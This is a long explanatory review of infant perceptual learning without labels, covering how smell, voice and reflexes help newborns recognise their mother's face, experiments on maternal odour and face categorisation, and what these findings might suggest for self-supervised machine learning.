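# How infants learn without labels, and what machine learning can take from it: co-occurring senses and reflexes as teachers

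## What a newborn starts with, and what learning without labels means

Infants learn to recognise people and objects in their first months, before they understand words and before anyone can tell them whether they are right. Psychologists have long asked how they do this. Some computer scientists ask too, because the machines they train have usually needed far more data than a child receives, or data that takes people a lot of work to prepare.

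A baby a few hours old lies against its mother's chest. Her skin warms its skin, and her breathing moves it up and down. Its inner ear senses the rocking when she shifts. It smells her breast and tastes her milk. It hears her voice, a door and a nurse's footsteps. It sees a large blurred oval with a dark upper edge and, beside it, a bright patch, which is the window.

An adult in the room sees the mother as one person, but her newborn receives her smell, her voice and the oval of her face as separate sensations, mixed with the sights and sounds of the door and the window. To recognise her, the baby has to group the sensations that come from her and leave out the rest. This sorting is called cue segregation, and the baby has to do it without anyone telling it which sensations belong together.

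### Learning with and without labels

A label is a correct answer that someone other than the learner attaches to an example, such as the word "face" on a photograph. Supervised learning uses labels to train a model. A neural network, for instance, produces a guess about the photograph, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's connections so that the next guess is closer to the label.

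In reinforcement learning, the learner receives a reward, which is a score for its action, instead of the correct answer. It then takes high-scoring actions more often.

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. A program hides part of a picture, the next word of a sentence or the next frame of a video, and trains a network to predict it from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so no person has to label the data. Contrastive learning, a variant, trains the network to form similar internal representations of things that occurred together, such as two views of one cup, and dissimilar representations of things that did not. Older papers often use the broader term "unsupervised learning" for any training without labels.

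A teaching signal is any signal, from outside the learner or inside it, that indicates how the learner's response should change. Examples include a label, a reward and the hidden half of a picture.

A newborn can make little use of labels. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) notes that one system for answering questions about images trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and that a child would have to ask about one question every second for a year to match that number. A year has roughly 30 million seconds, so the rate would be closer to one question every three seconds, day and night, which is no more plausible.

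In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) conclude by elimination that infants learn through self-supervision. Infants know hardly any words before about eight months, which rules out words as labels. They can do little with their bodies, which limits what they could learn from rewards for large movements. But their senses deliver rich information from birth. Cusack and colleagues propose that infants use their helpless months much as a large network uses its first phase of training, to build general representations that later help them learn particular tasks quickly.

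Learning from reward cannot be ruled out entirely. When a ribbon ties a three-month-old's ankle to a hanging mobile, the infant discovers within minutes that kicking moves it and kicks more, which is learning from reward in a small way. Cusack and his colleagues also allow that a caregiver's attention probably works as a reward. They leave open which self-supervised task an infant's brain might be solving.

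Reflexes are another possible source of teaching signals. A reflex here means a response to a stimulus that is in place before the learning it helps to explain. One example is turning the eyes towards a sound, and *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* (Streri, de Hevia and colleagues, 2013) cites an observation of this in a baby ten minutes old. The baby does not need to know that voices come from faces. If it looks towards a voice, it will often see a face moving in time with the sound, which gives it a matched pair of sight and sound to learn from. Using a crude early ability to produce the teaching signal for a better one is called bootstrapping.

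### The senses at birth

This kind of bootstrapping requires some senses to be more developed than others, as they are at birth. *Infant Perception* (Johnson, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, reports that touch receptors work from about 14 weeks of gestation. *Preparing for Life After Birth* (2019) describes how plugs of tissue block the fetal nasal cavities until about 28 weeks, after which amniotic fluid can carry odours to the smell receptors. Fetuses respond to odours at 28 to 30 weeks, and within hours of birth, babies distinguish the smell of their mother's breast from that of a stranger's.

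Hearing begins at around 24 weeks of pregnancy. *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?* (Hervais-Adelman and Townsend, 2025) reports that the mother's body weakens outside sound by 25 to 30 decibels, and that by one estimate only about 30 per cent of the phonetic detail of nearby speech gets through. Intonation survives much better, and that seems to be enough for newborns to tell their mother's voice from another woman's and their native language from a foreign one.

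Sight lags behind the other senses at birth. Almost no light enters the womb, and Johnson gives a newborn's acuity as 20/200 to 20/400, so the baby must be 20 feet away to see what a typical adult sees from 200 to 400 feet. At three months, contrast sensitivity is still about 50 times lower than an adult's, according to *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023). Acuity comes close to adult levels between six and twelve months and keeps improving until about age three.

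Newborns' sight is blurred but still useful. *Visual Acuity Thresholds in Preterm Newborns* (2024) cites evidence that an acuity of 0.5 cycles per degree is enough for two-day-olds to recognise faces. At that acuity, the finest stripes a baby can make out are about as wide per pair, one dark and one light, as a thumb at arm's length. The blur may even help infants learn. Several groups have found that networks learn visual categories better when trained on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later than when trained on sharp pictures throughout.

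Newborns also look longer at patterns with more detail in the upper half, as faces have, and they prefer speech to other sounds, though months of listening in the womb may have shaped the preference for speech. Researchers still disagree about whether the visual preference reflects an inborn template for faces or only a general preference for top-heavy shapes, and Johnson's entry lists this question among the field's controversies.

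In birds and mammals, the senses start working in a fixed order: touch and balance, then smell and taste, then hearing, then sight. The human dates for smell and hearing are too close to show which comes first, but both clearly precede sight. *Sensitive Periods, Vasotocin-Family Peptides, and the Evolution and Development of Social Behavior* (2017) summarises Turkewitz and Kenny's theory that this order is itself useful. An early sense develops with little competition, and a later one can build on associations the early one has formed. If all the senses started equally unformed on the same day, none could correct another. When a baby already responds to its mother's smell and voice, and her blurred face appears along with them, that response can serve as a teaching signal for sight. Experiments on maternal smell come closest to testing this in human infants.

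Animal experiments show that the order in which the senses develop matters, at least in kittens and owls. Opening kittens' eyes early disrupts the development of smell and, later, the coordination of smell with sight. In owls, disturbing the order in which hearing and sight develop impairs the ability to locate things by either sense. These results do not establish that the earlier sense acts as a teacher, because early sight might disrupt smell by competing with it for the same developing tissue.

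### Whether the senses start apart or together

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much infants must learn from co-occurring senses. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, held that a newborn's perception is too poor to yield knowledge and that knowledge comes from action. As Streri and colleagues describe his theory, the process starts with reflexes such as sucking and grasping, which become deliberate actions with practice. By acting on objects over the first two years, the child builds up a picture of the world. In this view, sight, touch and hearing are unrelated at first, and the child learns to connect them by handling things.

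The American psychologist Eleanor Gibson took the opposite view. She held that properties such as shape, rhythm and duration, which belong to no single sense, are available to all the senses from birth. In her view, a baby who watches and hears a ball bounce does not need to learn that the rhythm it sees matches the rhythm it hears. The baby instead develops the ability to tell apart what each sense contributes.

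Piaget and Gibson disagree about when a child begins to perceive one set of people and things through all the senses. Piaget thought this ability develops late, while Gibson thought it is present from the start. If Piaget is right, an infant has to learn from experience that voices and faces go together at all. If Gibson is right, the infant already links a voice and a face by their timing, and only has to learn which voice goes with which face.

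The best-known evidence for Gibson's side comes from Streri and Gentaz. They placed a cylinder or prism about a centimetre across in a newborn's hand, out of its sight, until the baby held it for less and less time. Then they showed the baby much larger versions of both shapes. The babies looked longer at the shape they had not held, which suggests that they recognised by sight the shape they had only touched. The ability disappears at five months and returns at six. Streri and colleagues attribute the gap to babies starting to coordinate reaching with sight.

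Looking times need careful interpretation, though. Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of sounds and found that the babies looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects as sounds. Anobile and colleagues adapted the method, playing the sounds for a while before showing any picture, and found that newborns looked longer at pictures with a different number. Each result shows that newborns noticed the relation between sound and picture. But if a preference in either direction counts as success, a positive result is easier to get than it seems.

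Evidence for Piaget's side comes mostly from neurons and reaction times. *The emergence of the multisensory brain* (Nava, Giraud and Bolognini, 2023) reviews work on the cat's superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that steers the eyes and head. At birth its cells respond only to touch. They begin responding to sound and light at about ten days, but take weeks more to respond more strongly to a sight and a sound together than to either alone. This stronger response does not develop in cats raised in the dark. People born with cataracts also combine the senses less well as adults, even when surgeons restore their sight within the first year. In one study of infants with ordinary sight, aged one to ten months, only those eight months or older turned faster towards a light and a sound together than towards either alone.

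Monti, Molholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Competition the Default Configuration of Cross‐Sensory Interactions?*, judge the data to be closer to Piaget's view. They go further than he did, because their simulations fit best when sight and hearing begin by inhibiting each other. But they fitted the model to the reaction times of six- and seven-year-olds, the youngest group for whom they had data, so the fit provides little direct evidence about newborns.

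Much of the conflict arises because the two sides have measured different things. Nava and her co-authors distinguish crossmodal interaction, where one sense influences the response to another, from multisensory integration, where the brain merges the two into a single, stronger response. Newborns show plenty of crossmodal interaction, but multisensory integration takes months to appear and years to mature. On several tasks, children under about eight still rely on one sense at a time. Researchers now broadly accept both findings, so neither Piaget nor Gibson was entirely right. They still disagree about how far the newborn's early links are inborn. Dionne-Dostie, Paquette and colleagues called the question debatable in *Multisensory Integration and Child Neurodevelopment* (2015), and it remains so, partly because a fetus has months in the womb to learn links between touch and hearing.

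### The argument from infants to machines

Infants learn to recognise people and things from little data and without labels. They rely in part on reflexes and on co-occurrence, which means that two cues appear at the same time or place more often than they would by chance. Machines lack some of these resources and would gain from having them.

*The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), by the psychologist Smith and the computer scientist Gasser, is an early and full statement of the case. It offers six lessons for building an intelligent agent: it should have several senses, develop in stages, have a body in a physical world, explore without a goal, grow up among others, and learn a language. The lesson about the senses matters most here. When a baby turns an apple over in its hand, the apple's feel and look change at the same time. Each sense can therefore provide a teaching signal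 for the other, and the senses "educate each other, without an external teacher".

Smith and Gasser's best example concerns transparent boxes. Nine-month-olds can fetch a toy from an opaque box with an opening on one side, but they do worse when the box is clear, because they reach straight for the toy and hit the wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds buckets to play with at home, clear for some babies and opaque for others, and gave the parents no instructions except to leave the buckets in the toy box. A month later, the babies with clear buckets quickly found the opening in a clear box, and the others failed. Smith and Gasser conclude that the babies had learned through touch what a solid transparent surface looks like. That is probably right, although a month of practice at reaching around clear walls might have helped even if the babies hadn't learned to recognize them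 by sight.

In *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020) updated the case for learning from infants to cover deep neural networks, with five lessons. Inborn structure guides infants from the start; they learn statistical relations across many senses; their input changes in stages as they grow; they seek out what they can learn from; and other people help them. The researchers challenged the assumption that enough data will fix everything. In 2022 they published a journal version built on three principles, which Trinity College Dublin's *Are babies the key to the next generation of artificial intelligence?* (2022) lists as in-built preferences, richer data from all the senses, and a path of development.

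How little data infants need depends on what one counts. Cusack and his co-authors assume one new object every ten seconds for ten waking hours a day, or 3,600 a day and about 1.3 million in the first year. They estimate that an infant needs tens of thousands of times less data and energy than a large model. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) disputes that the data are limited, calling them "massive" but concentrated on two or three faces and a small set of household objects, seen from every angle and at all hours. These descriptions can both be true, because an infant meets few individual faces and objects but sees each of them an enormous number of times. How infants get from those few to faces and cups in general needs explaining.

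The claim about machines has held up least well. Progress continued after Zaadnoordijk said in 2022 that it was stalling in many areas because people had to curate datasets so painstakingly. Self-supervised training on huge quantities of unlabelled text went on to produce highly capable systems that have no sense of smell and no reflexes. The remaining claim is narrower and easier to test. Infant-like resources might reduce the data a machine needs, or the human work of selecting it. They might also help a machine keep learning, since a network that trains on all the examples of one category and then all the examples of another often loses what it learned about the first, which is called catastrophic interference. In 2020, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues already doubted that infant learning would be equally useful for every purpose, and expected some of their lessons to help only on particular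 tasks.

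## How smell, voice and warmth lead an infant to its mother's face

A newborn finds its mother's breast, mainly by smell and touch, before it can recognise her face. Feeding then keeps it close to her face for hours each day, where it can also smell her and hear her voice. Within about a week it can tell her from another woman by smell, by voice and, in a limited way, by sight. Because it knows her smell and voice first, researchers have asked whether these help it learn her face.

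### From the womb to the breast

A fetus swallows amniotic fluid for months, and both this fluid and its mother's milk carry traces of what she has eaten. *Olfaction in the Multisensory Processing of Faces* (Damon, Mezrai and colleagues, 2021) describes a chemical overlap between amniotic fluid and both colostrum (the thick first milk) and later milk. A newborn has therefore been exposed to part of the smell of milk before its first feed.

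Schaal, Marlier and Soussignan tested in 2000 whether fetuses learn such smells. In the days after birth, babies whose mothers had eaten anise-flavoured food late in pregnancy turned towards the smell of anise, while the other babies ignored it or turned away. In a 1998 study by the same researchers, two-day-old breastfed babies given a choice between the smells of amniotic fluid and colostrum turned to both about equally. By four days they preferred the smell of milk. Feeding does not fully explain the attraction to milk. Marlier and Schaal found in 2005 that bottle-fed newborns turned more towards the smell of human milk, which they had never drunk, than towards that of their own formula.

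A healthy newborn laid naked on its mother's chest straight after birth will usually work its way to a nipple and start to suck without help. Midwives call this the breast crawl. Widström and colleagues timed it in 1987. The babies lay fairly still for about a quarter of an hour, then began to mouth and root. They first brought a hand to the mouth at about 34 minutes, and on average they were sucking at about 55 minutes.

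In *Does the Newborn Baby Find the Nipple by Smell?* (1994), Varendi, Porter and Winberg had 30 mothers wash one breast, then laid each baby face down between the two. Twenty-two of the babies went to the unwashed breast, where chance would give 15. Two years later the same team wetted one breast with amniotic fluid, and 23 of 30 babies chose that one. In both experiments the breasts also offered warmth and a nipple to feel, so the babies needed smell only to choose between two similar targets. In 2001, Varendi and Porter removed the other cues by laying newborns on a warming bed with a pad a short way in front of the nose. More babies reached the pad when it carried the smell of the mother's breast than when it was clean.

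Part of that smell comes from small glands in the areola, the dark ring around the nipple. In 2009 Doucet and colleagues held the glands' secretion under the noses of three-day-olds. The infants moved their mouths more in response to it than to several other smells, even though it came from women they had never met. The researchers think this response is inborn, although the infants could have learned some of it during three days of breastfeeding.

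The evidence that warmth guides the crawl is much weaker. Zanardo and Straface reported in 2015 that the areola is warmer than the rest of the breast in the first two days after birth, and they proposed that this helps the baby find it. Their measurements establish the temperature difference, but testing whether babies steer by it would require offering them two equally scented targets at different temperatures. The babies on the warming bed crawled towards a scented pad, so newborns can crawl to a scent without a warm areola. Skin contact does keep a newborn warm and calm, which probably helps it search.

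Once the baby's face reaches the breast, touch guides the baby to the nipple. A brush against the cheek or lips triggers the rooting reflex, in which the baby turns towards the touch with its mouth open, and a nipple against the palate triggers sucking. Each response brings the baby to the stimulus for the next one. So a baby who knows nothing about faces spends much of its waking time about 30 centimetres from one, close enough to see it with poor eyesight.

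Smell also affects whether the baby is looking. Durand, Baudouin and colleagues (2013), in *Eye-Catching Odors*, cite evidence that newborns keep their eyes open longer when they smell their mother's breast. The smell could simply arouse the baby, without the baby linking it to anything it sees. That would still be useful, because the mother's face is usually in front of the baby when she feeds it.

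### Recognising her smell and voice

In 1975, Aidan Macfarlane published the classic test of whether babies know their own mother's smell. He hung a breast pad on each side of a baby's face, timed how long the baby turned towards each, and then swapped them. When one pad was the mother's and the other was clean, 17 of 20 babies spent more time turned towards their mother's. They might just have liked the smell of milk, so he replaced the clean pad with one from another nursing mother. Two-day-olds then showed no preference, but 22 of 32 babies turned more towards their own mother's pad at six days, and 25 of 32 did at eight to ten days. Because the preference for their own mother appeared over the first week, the results suggest that the babies learned it at the breast.

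*Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) reviews the finding that breastfed two-week-olds prefer their mother's odour to another woman's, while bottle-fed ones do not. The original experiments (Cernoch and Porter, 1985) used pads from the armpit, so the babies could not have been choosing by the smell of milk alone. The breastfed babies showed no sign of knowing their father's smell. Cernoch and Porter attribute these results to exposure, since a breastfed baby spends long periods with its nose against its mother's bare skin and a bottle-fed baby gets less of this contact. But nobody assigned the babies to breast or bottle, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

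Babies recognize their mother's voice sooner. DeCasper and Fifer (1980), in *Of Human Bonding*, gave ten newborns, all under three days old, a dummy wired to a tape recorder. Babies suck in bursts separated by pauses, and the researchers first measured each baby's typical pause. For five babies, a burst after a longer pause than usual then played a recording of their own mother reading a children's story, and a burst after a shorter pause played another baby's mother reading it. The researchers reversed the rule for the other five. Eight of the ten changed their pauses in the direction that produced their own mother's voice.

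Without the reversed rule, the result could have come from babies slowing down or speeding up as the session went on. The experiment also shows that babies in their first days can learn within a few minutes when the reward is a voice. These babies had spent at most about 12 hours with their mothers since birth, so they more likely learned the preference in the womb. DeCasper and Prescott supported this in 1984 when they found that newborns who had spent several hours with their fathers did not prefer their father's voice to another man's.

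### The face that comes with the voice

Newborns also come to recognise their mother by sight within days, though fairly crudely at first. Bushnell, Sai and Mullin (1989) sat mothers and strangers with similar hair side by side in front of babies about two days old. The babies looked longer at their mother even when air freshener masked her smell. Pascalis and colleagues (1995) repeated the result with four-day-olds, but the preference disappeared when both women covered their hair with scarves. Newborns therefore seem to recognise their mother's face mostly by the contrast where her hair meets her skin, which is consistent with their poor eyesight.

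Sai (2005), in *The Role of the Mother's Voice in Developing Mother's Face Preference*, tested whether seeing the mother's face is enough for a baby to learn it. Some mothers talked to their newborns as usual while caring for them. Others agreed not to speak to their babies between birth and the test, though the babies still saw them. Sai then showed each baby its mother and a stranger, both silent. Babies who had heard their mother speak while they looked at her preferred her face, while the others showed no preference.

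Sai's interpretation is that babies know the voice from the womb and use it to pick out the face that appears with it. If so, the voice serves as a label, although nobody attaches it and the baby needs no words. The experiment is valuable because the babies were tested without the voice. They could still use something they had learned about the face, so the voice had affected their learning as well as their behavior while they heard it.

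Sai's result may not be due to the voice itself, because a mother who is not allowed to speak to her baby is likely to behave differently in other ways. Her mouth and eyes move less, and she may hold the baby's gaze for shorter periods, so the babies in the silent group may have seen a less lively face. *When your nose knows what you see* (Rekow, 2020) cites a second experiment, in which Guellaï and colleagues found in 2011 that newborns also learn a stranger's face better when they hear the stranger's voice with it. This makes it more likely that speech itself helps. It also weakens the case that the voice has to be familiar, because the babies had never heard these women before. Newborns may learn a talking face better because the talk keeps them alert, or because the lips move in time with the sound, a cue that other experiments have studied in detail.

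### Smell and looking at four months

Smell, by contrast, lingers in the air for minutes without marking a moment or an exact place, and the mother's smell is there whether the baby is looking at her, at a visitor or at the ceiling. If smell helps with faces, it must do so as background context. Infants do use smells in this way. Durand and colleagues mention that three-month-olds who have learned to move a mobile by kicking remember the trick better the next day if the same smell is present.

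Durand's team tested whether a mother's smell changes what her baby looks at, using a method that nearly all later studies copied. Each mother wore a plain cotton T-shirt in bed for three nights, without perfume, and kept it in a sealed bag during the day. The researchers then laid a shirt on the chest of each of 48 four-month-olds, just under the chin. Half the babies got their mother's shirt and half got an identical unworn one. The babies saw an unfamiliar woman's face beside a car while a camera tracked their eyes.

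In 30-second trials, babies with the unworn shirt looked at the face for an average of 10 seconds and at the car for 6.5. With their mother's shirt, they looked at the face for 13.5 seconds and at the car for 6. They spent most of the extra time on the eyes, where looking time rose from 4.2 seconds to 6.7. The smell did not change where the babies looked first or how often they switched between the pictures. The smell was also faint. Nine adults who later sniffed the shirts rated their intensity on a seven-point scale, giving the worn ones 5.1 and the unworn ones 4.3.

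If the smell had merely woken the babies up, they should have looked longer at the cars too. Durand and colleagues use the same reasoning against two other explanations: that a familiar smell made the babies feel safe enough to explore, and that they noticed a mismatch between their mother's smell and a stranger's face. The reasoning is weaker here, because a baby that feels safe may become bolder with strangers in particular, and a mismatch would make it look back at the face rather than the car. The researchers return to both possibilities when they discuss the eyes, but they prefer the explanation that infants have learned to link human smells with human faces in general. Babies spend a lot of time in their mother's arms while other people lean in and talk to them, so they smell her while seeing many faces besides her own.

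The team tested 79 infants but had to exclude 31, mostly because they were restless or the eye tracker lost track of their gaze. Each baby wore only one shirt, so the study compared different babies rather than the same baby in different shirts.

### Frequency tagging

Looking times don't show whether the smell helps a baby recognise a face as a face, or makes the baby more interested in a face it would have recognised just as easily anyway. Either could make the baby look longer. Leleu, Rekow and colleagues (2020), in *Maternal odor shapes rapid face categorization in the infant brain*, tried to measure the recognition directly. They used frequency tagging, in which researchers repeat a stimulus at a fixed rate and look for the same rate in the brain's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the scalp.

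Four-month-olds sat in a car seat in front of a screen that showed six photographs a second without a break. Most showed animals, plants or manufactured objects, but every sixth showed a face, so a face appeared once a second.

If a baby's brain responded to all the pictures in the same way, its activity would repeat six times a second. Breaking the signal into frequencies would show a peak at 6 hertz, smaller ones at multiples such as 12 and 18, and none at 1 hertz. If the brain responds differently to faces, an extra response occurs once a second and produces a peak at 1 hertz. For that peak to be strong, the brain has to tell faces from many other kinds of thing and respond similarly to faces that look very different, because a reaction to only a few of them would not recur every second. Psychologists call this combination categorisation. The 66 faces in the experiment varied in identity,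 angle, lighting and position, and each kept its natural background, so no single patch of light or colour could distinguish them from the other pictures.

The peak at 6 hertz shows how strongly the visual system responds to the stream of pictures as a whole. It normally grows when a person pays more attention, so researchers can check from the same recording whether the baby was more alert in one condition than in the other.

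The method suits infants because they only have to watch. A sequence gives 32 seconds of usable signal, enough to separate frequencies 1/32 of a hertz apart. The brain's response to faces falls into one of these narrow frequency bands, while electrical noise from the baby's movements spreads across all of them. The researchers use the neighbouring bands to estimate the noise, then subtract it. Leleu and colleagues needed between two and nine minutes of viewing from each infant.

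They tested 25 infants and got usable data from 18. Each baby was given both the mother's shirt and the unworn one, which alternated every two sequences. The 1-hertz response averaged 0.32 microvolts with the unworn shirt and 1.52 with the mother's (p = .004 for the difference) over the right side of the back of the head, where adults' responses to faces are also strongest. The left side showed no clear difference. The 6-hertz response rose by 0.35 microvolts from an average of about 4.65, well within what chance would produce.

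The choice of electrodes favoured this result. The team averaged three that had each shown a significant response with the mother's shirt, and electrodes picked for a strong response in one condition tend to show a difference from the other. When each electrode was analysed separately, only the one furthest back, over the visual cortex, showed a reliable increase. But that increase was large, at 2.25 microvolts, and 17 of the 18 infants showed it to some degree.

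### Cars and things that look like faces

A steady smell might help a baby notice anything that recurs in a rapid stream of pictures, not only faces. Rekow, Leleu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Categorization of objects and faces in the infant brain* by replacing the faces with 66 photographs of cars and keeping everything else the same. They again had usable data from 18 four-month-olds.

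The infants' brains did respond to cars once a second, though only at one electrode. The response was 1.19 microvolts with the unworn shirt and 0.79 with the mother's, so if anything her smell lowered it. The difference was not significant, but that can simply mean a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was 0.28, meaning the data were about three and a half times as likely if the smell had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. The direct comparison with the earlier group provides stronger evidence. It showed that the smell affected the responses to faces and cars differently, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = .0004).

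In the next experiment, published in 2021, the group showed 20 four-month-olds objects that happen to look like faces, such as a household item with two knobs above a slot. According to Nava and colleagues, the response to these objects was about equal over the two halves of the brain when infants smelled the unworn shirt, but larger over the right half than the left when they smelled their mother's. Rekow's thesis reports that some infants responded to the objects as a separate category only when they could smell their mother, so for them the smell did more than strengthen an existing response.

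Adults responded differently from infants. In the thesis, Rekow also showed them faces, cars and face-like objects while they smelled human body odour, petrol or neither. Body odour strengthened their response to face-like objects but not their response to real faces, which was already strong. Petrol did not strengthen their response to cars. Adults apparently still link the smell of people with the sight of them, and the link shows when the picture is ambiguous.

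### The benefit fades with age

Psychologists use the term intersensory facilitation for cases where a matching cue in one sense improves the response in another. They had already found that, for sight and sound, this effect shrinks as infants grow and a single sense becomes enough for the task. In *Olfactory-to-visual facilitation in the infant brain declines gradually*, Rekow, Baudouin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline with smell, testing 50 infants aged 4 to 12 months with the stream of faces and objects and both kinds of shirt.

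With the unworn shirt, the response to faces grew with age, from 0.26 microvolts at four months to 2.61 at twelve on the best-fitting line. The benefit of the mother's smell fell with age. At the electrode where Leleu and colleagues had found their largest effect, the smell increased the response by an estimated 2.40 microvolts at four months but reduced it by 1.95 at twelve. Age accounted for 31 per cent of the variation between infants in how much the smell helped (R² = .31). The general response to the stream of pictures did not change with age or smell.

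This study also partly addresses the concern about electrode choice, because the researchers chose the electrodes from responses averaged over both shirts. However, the decline appeared at only one of the four electrodes they analysed. They also tested each infant at a single age, so the decline comes from comparing younger and older babies rather than following the same babies over time.

The researchers' preferred explanation is inverse effectiveness, the principle that a second sense adds most when the first responds weakly on its own. Physiologists first described it in single nerve cells. Four-month-olds can barely tell faces from other things at a glance, so the smell helps them, but one-year-olds do this easily and have little room to improve. Other changes during the first year may also explain the difference. The mother's smell may alter as she breastfeeds less, although the researchers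 found no sign that feeding method mattered. Infants may come to connect her smell only with her own face, not with faces in general. They also see fewer faces and more hands as the year goes on, which would weaken the connection between her smell and faces.

Kiseleva, Rekow and colleagues (2024), in *Olfactory facilitation of visual categorization in the 4-month-old brain*, varied the difficulty of the task among 42 infants, all four months old. Half saw the natural photographs, and half saw simplified pictures in which the faces resembled one another more. Without the mother's smell, the simplified faces produced a larger response than the natural ones, and adding her smell did not increase it. With the natural photographs, her smell increased the response as before. Since the infants were the same age, neither a change in the mother's smell nor a year of experience can explain the difference.

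In *The inverse effectiveness of maternal odor on rapid face categorization*, Kiseleva (2023) reports the reverse test, which made the task harder for twelve-month-olds by doubling the speed of the pictures. This weakened their response to faces, so inverse effectiveness predicts that the mother's smell should help again. Instead, the smell lowered that response further, along with the general response to the pictures. Kiseleva suggests that the infants were overloaded. That may be right, but the explanation came after the prediction had failed, and inverse effectiveness remains well supported only at four months.

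### Other people's smells

The unworn shirt used as a control in the frequency-tagging studies carries no human smell, so those studies cannot show whether a baby needs its own mother's smell or would respond to anyone's. Other experiments give mixed answers. Kiseleva describes a 2020 experiment in which Durand and colleagues showed four-month-olds their mother's face beside a stranger's. Infants of this age normally look more at the stranger, but these infants looked more at their mother when they could smell a mother, whether their own or another baby's. In another 2020 study, Jessen found that seven-month-olds had a weaker brain response to fearful faces when they smelled their own mother, and that an unfamiliar mother's smell had a smaller effect in the same direction.

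A father's smell is a useful test because a baby has had less chance to learn it before birth. Düfeld and Jessen (2026), in *How Does Paternal Odor Influence Perception of Fearful and Happy Faces*, recorded the brain responses of 30 seven-month-olds as they looked at happy and fearful faces of men and women. Each baby made two visits, one with a shirt that the baby's own father had slept in and one with the shirt of another baby's father. In most cases neither the parent present nor the experimenter who placed the shirt knew whose it was, a precaution that Rekow's car study lacked.

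The father's smell changed one response, a slow wave over the front and middle of the head that researchers associate with attention. When infants smelled their own father's shirt, the wave was larger for fearful male faces than for happy ones, about 18 microvolts compared with 9. The wave did not differ between fearful and happy male faces when they smelled the other man's shirt, or between fearful and happy female faces with either shirt. The smell did not affect an earlier response at the back of the head, which reflects the processing of the face itself.

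Düfeld and Jessen had predicted the opposite. Based on the results for mothers, they expected the father's smell to calm the infants and so weaken their response to fear. They speculate that the familiar smell led the infants to look for their father among the men on the screen. Another possibility is that his smell is not familiar enough to soothe them. The infants spent an average of 21 hours a day with their mothers and 9 with their fathers, though time with the father did not predict the size of the effect. Also, in nearly every session the mother was in the room and the father was not, which reverses the usual link between a parent's smell and presence. The study shows that by seven months infants can tell their own father's smell from another man's, an ability they probably learned after birth. The experiment did not test whether his smell also helps them distinguish men's faces from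 other things.

### Whether the smell teaches

The experiments make general arousal an unlikely explanation at four months. Arousal would have increased looking at cars in Durand's study, the response to cars in Rekow's, and the response to all pictures in every frequency-tagging experiment with infants of that age, but none of these increased. In the visual-demand study, the same smell helped four-month-olds with hard pictures but not with easy ones, which a simple boost to alertness would not predict either.

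The experiments do not rule out the possibility that the smell increases attention to faces in particular. A baby that smells its mother may expect company and be readier to notice anyone who appears, which would increase its response to faces and face-like things but not to cars. Leleu and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which the smell activates face-responsive brain cells before a face appears. In adults, body odour alone activates part of the brain region that processes faces. On this account, the smell primes a category that the infant already has. This leaves open how the smell became connected with faces. Co-occurrence in the mother's arms is the most natural explanation, but the experiments start when that connection is already in place.

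To count as teaching, the smell would have to cause a change that lasts after it is gone. The shirt experiments were not designed to find such a change. They measured the smell's effect while the baby was breathing it. Because the shirts alternated, any lasting improvement from the mother's shirt would have carried over into the sequences with the unworn shirt and made the difference between them smaller. Sai's experiment with the voice comes closer to a test of teaching, since those babies had to recognise the face in silence, but its result is harder to interpret because a silent mother is also less lively.

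Durand and colleagues cite experiments in which infants associated an arbitrary smell with an arbitrary object and later remembered the smell as one of the object's properties. This is some evidence that infants can learn a lasting link between a smell and something they see, but it doesn't show that the smell helped them form a visual category. Researchers have more freedom with newborn animals than with babies to pair a smell with a reward and follow what is learned from the first day.

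Other labs also need to repeat the frequency-tagging results. All the experiments that use this method with maternal smell come from one group in Dijon, mostly with about 20 infants for each kind of picture. The group has found the effect at four months several times with natural faces, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. But its true size is uncertain, and the group's usual ways of testing and analysing could affect every study in the same way. Jessen's group in Lübeck, using a different measure and older babies, has found independent evidence that parents' smells change how infants respond to faces.

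To separate teaching from priming, researchers could show infants an unfamiliar category, with a distinctive smell for half of them, and test the next day, without the smell, which infants' brains respond to new examples. Rekow and colleagues' work with cars suggests that this is feasible. Few four-month-olds can have looked closely at cars, yet the infants' response to them tended to grow during a session of less than ten minutes, without labels or help from their mother's smell.

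## How infants tell which sights and sounds belong together

When two people lean over a cot and one of them talks, the baby may smell both, but only the speaker's mouth moves in time with the words.

To learn whose voice it is hearing, a baby has to group its sensations by the person or thing that caused them. There are two ways to group two sensations (together or apart), five ways to group three, and 115,975 ways to group ten. A baby cannot work through them all, so it needs evidence that rules out most of them at once.

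### Relations infants can perceive and relations they must learn

A baby can detect some relations between the senses in an unfamiliar object, such as the rhythm shared by the sight and sound of Gibson's bouncing ball. Psychologists call properties that more than one sense can pick up amodal. These include rhythm and tempo, as well as shape and texture, which can be both seen and felt.

Other relations between sights and sounds are arbitrary. A baby can't infer a speaker's hairline from the pitch of their voice, or the word "cup" from the look of a cup. It can learn such pairs only by experiencing them together, but it also experiences many things together that have no lasting connection. For example, it often hears its mother's voice while seeing her cardigan, the cot and the visitor beside her.

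Bahrick and Lickliter (2000), in *Intersensory Redundancy Guides Attentional Selectivity and Perceptual Learning in Infancy*, proposed that infants use information shared across senses, such as rhythm and timing, to learn arbitrary pairings of sights and sounds. They call information intersensory redundancy when it reaches two or more senses at the same time and from the same place. They argue that this redundancy captures an infant's attention, so the infant learns about rhythm and timing before colour or pitch. It also keeps the infant attending to sights and sounds from one event, which makes the arbitrary pairs it learns more likely to be correct.

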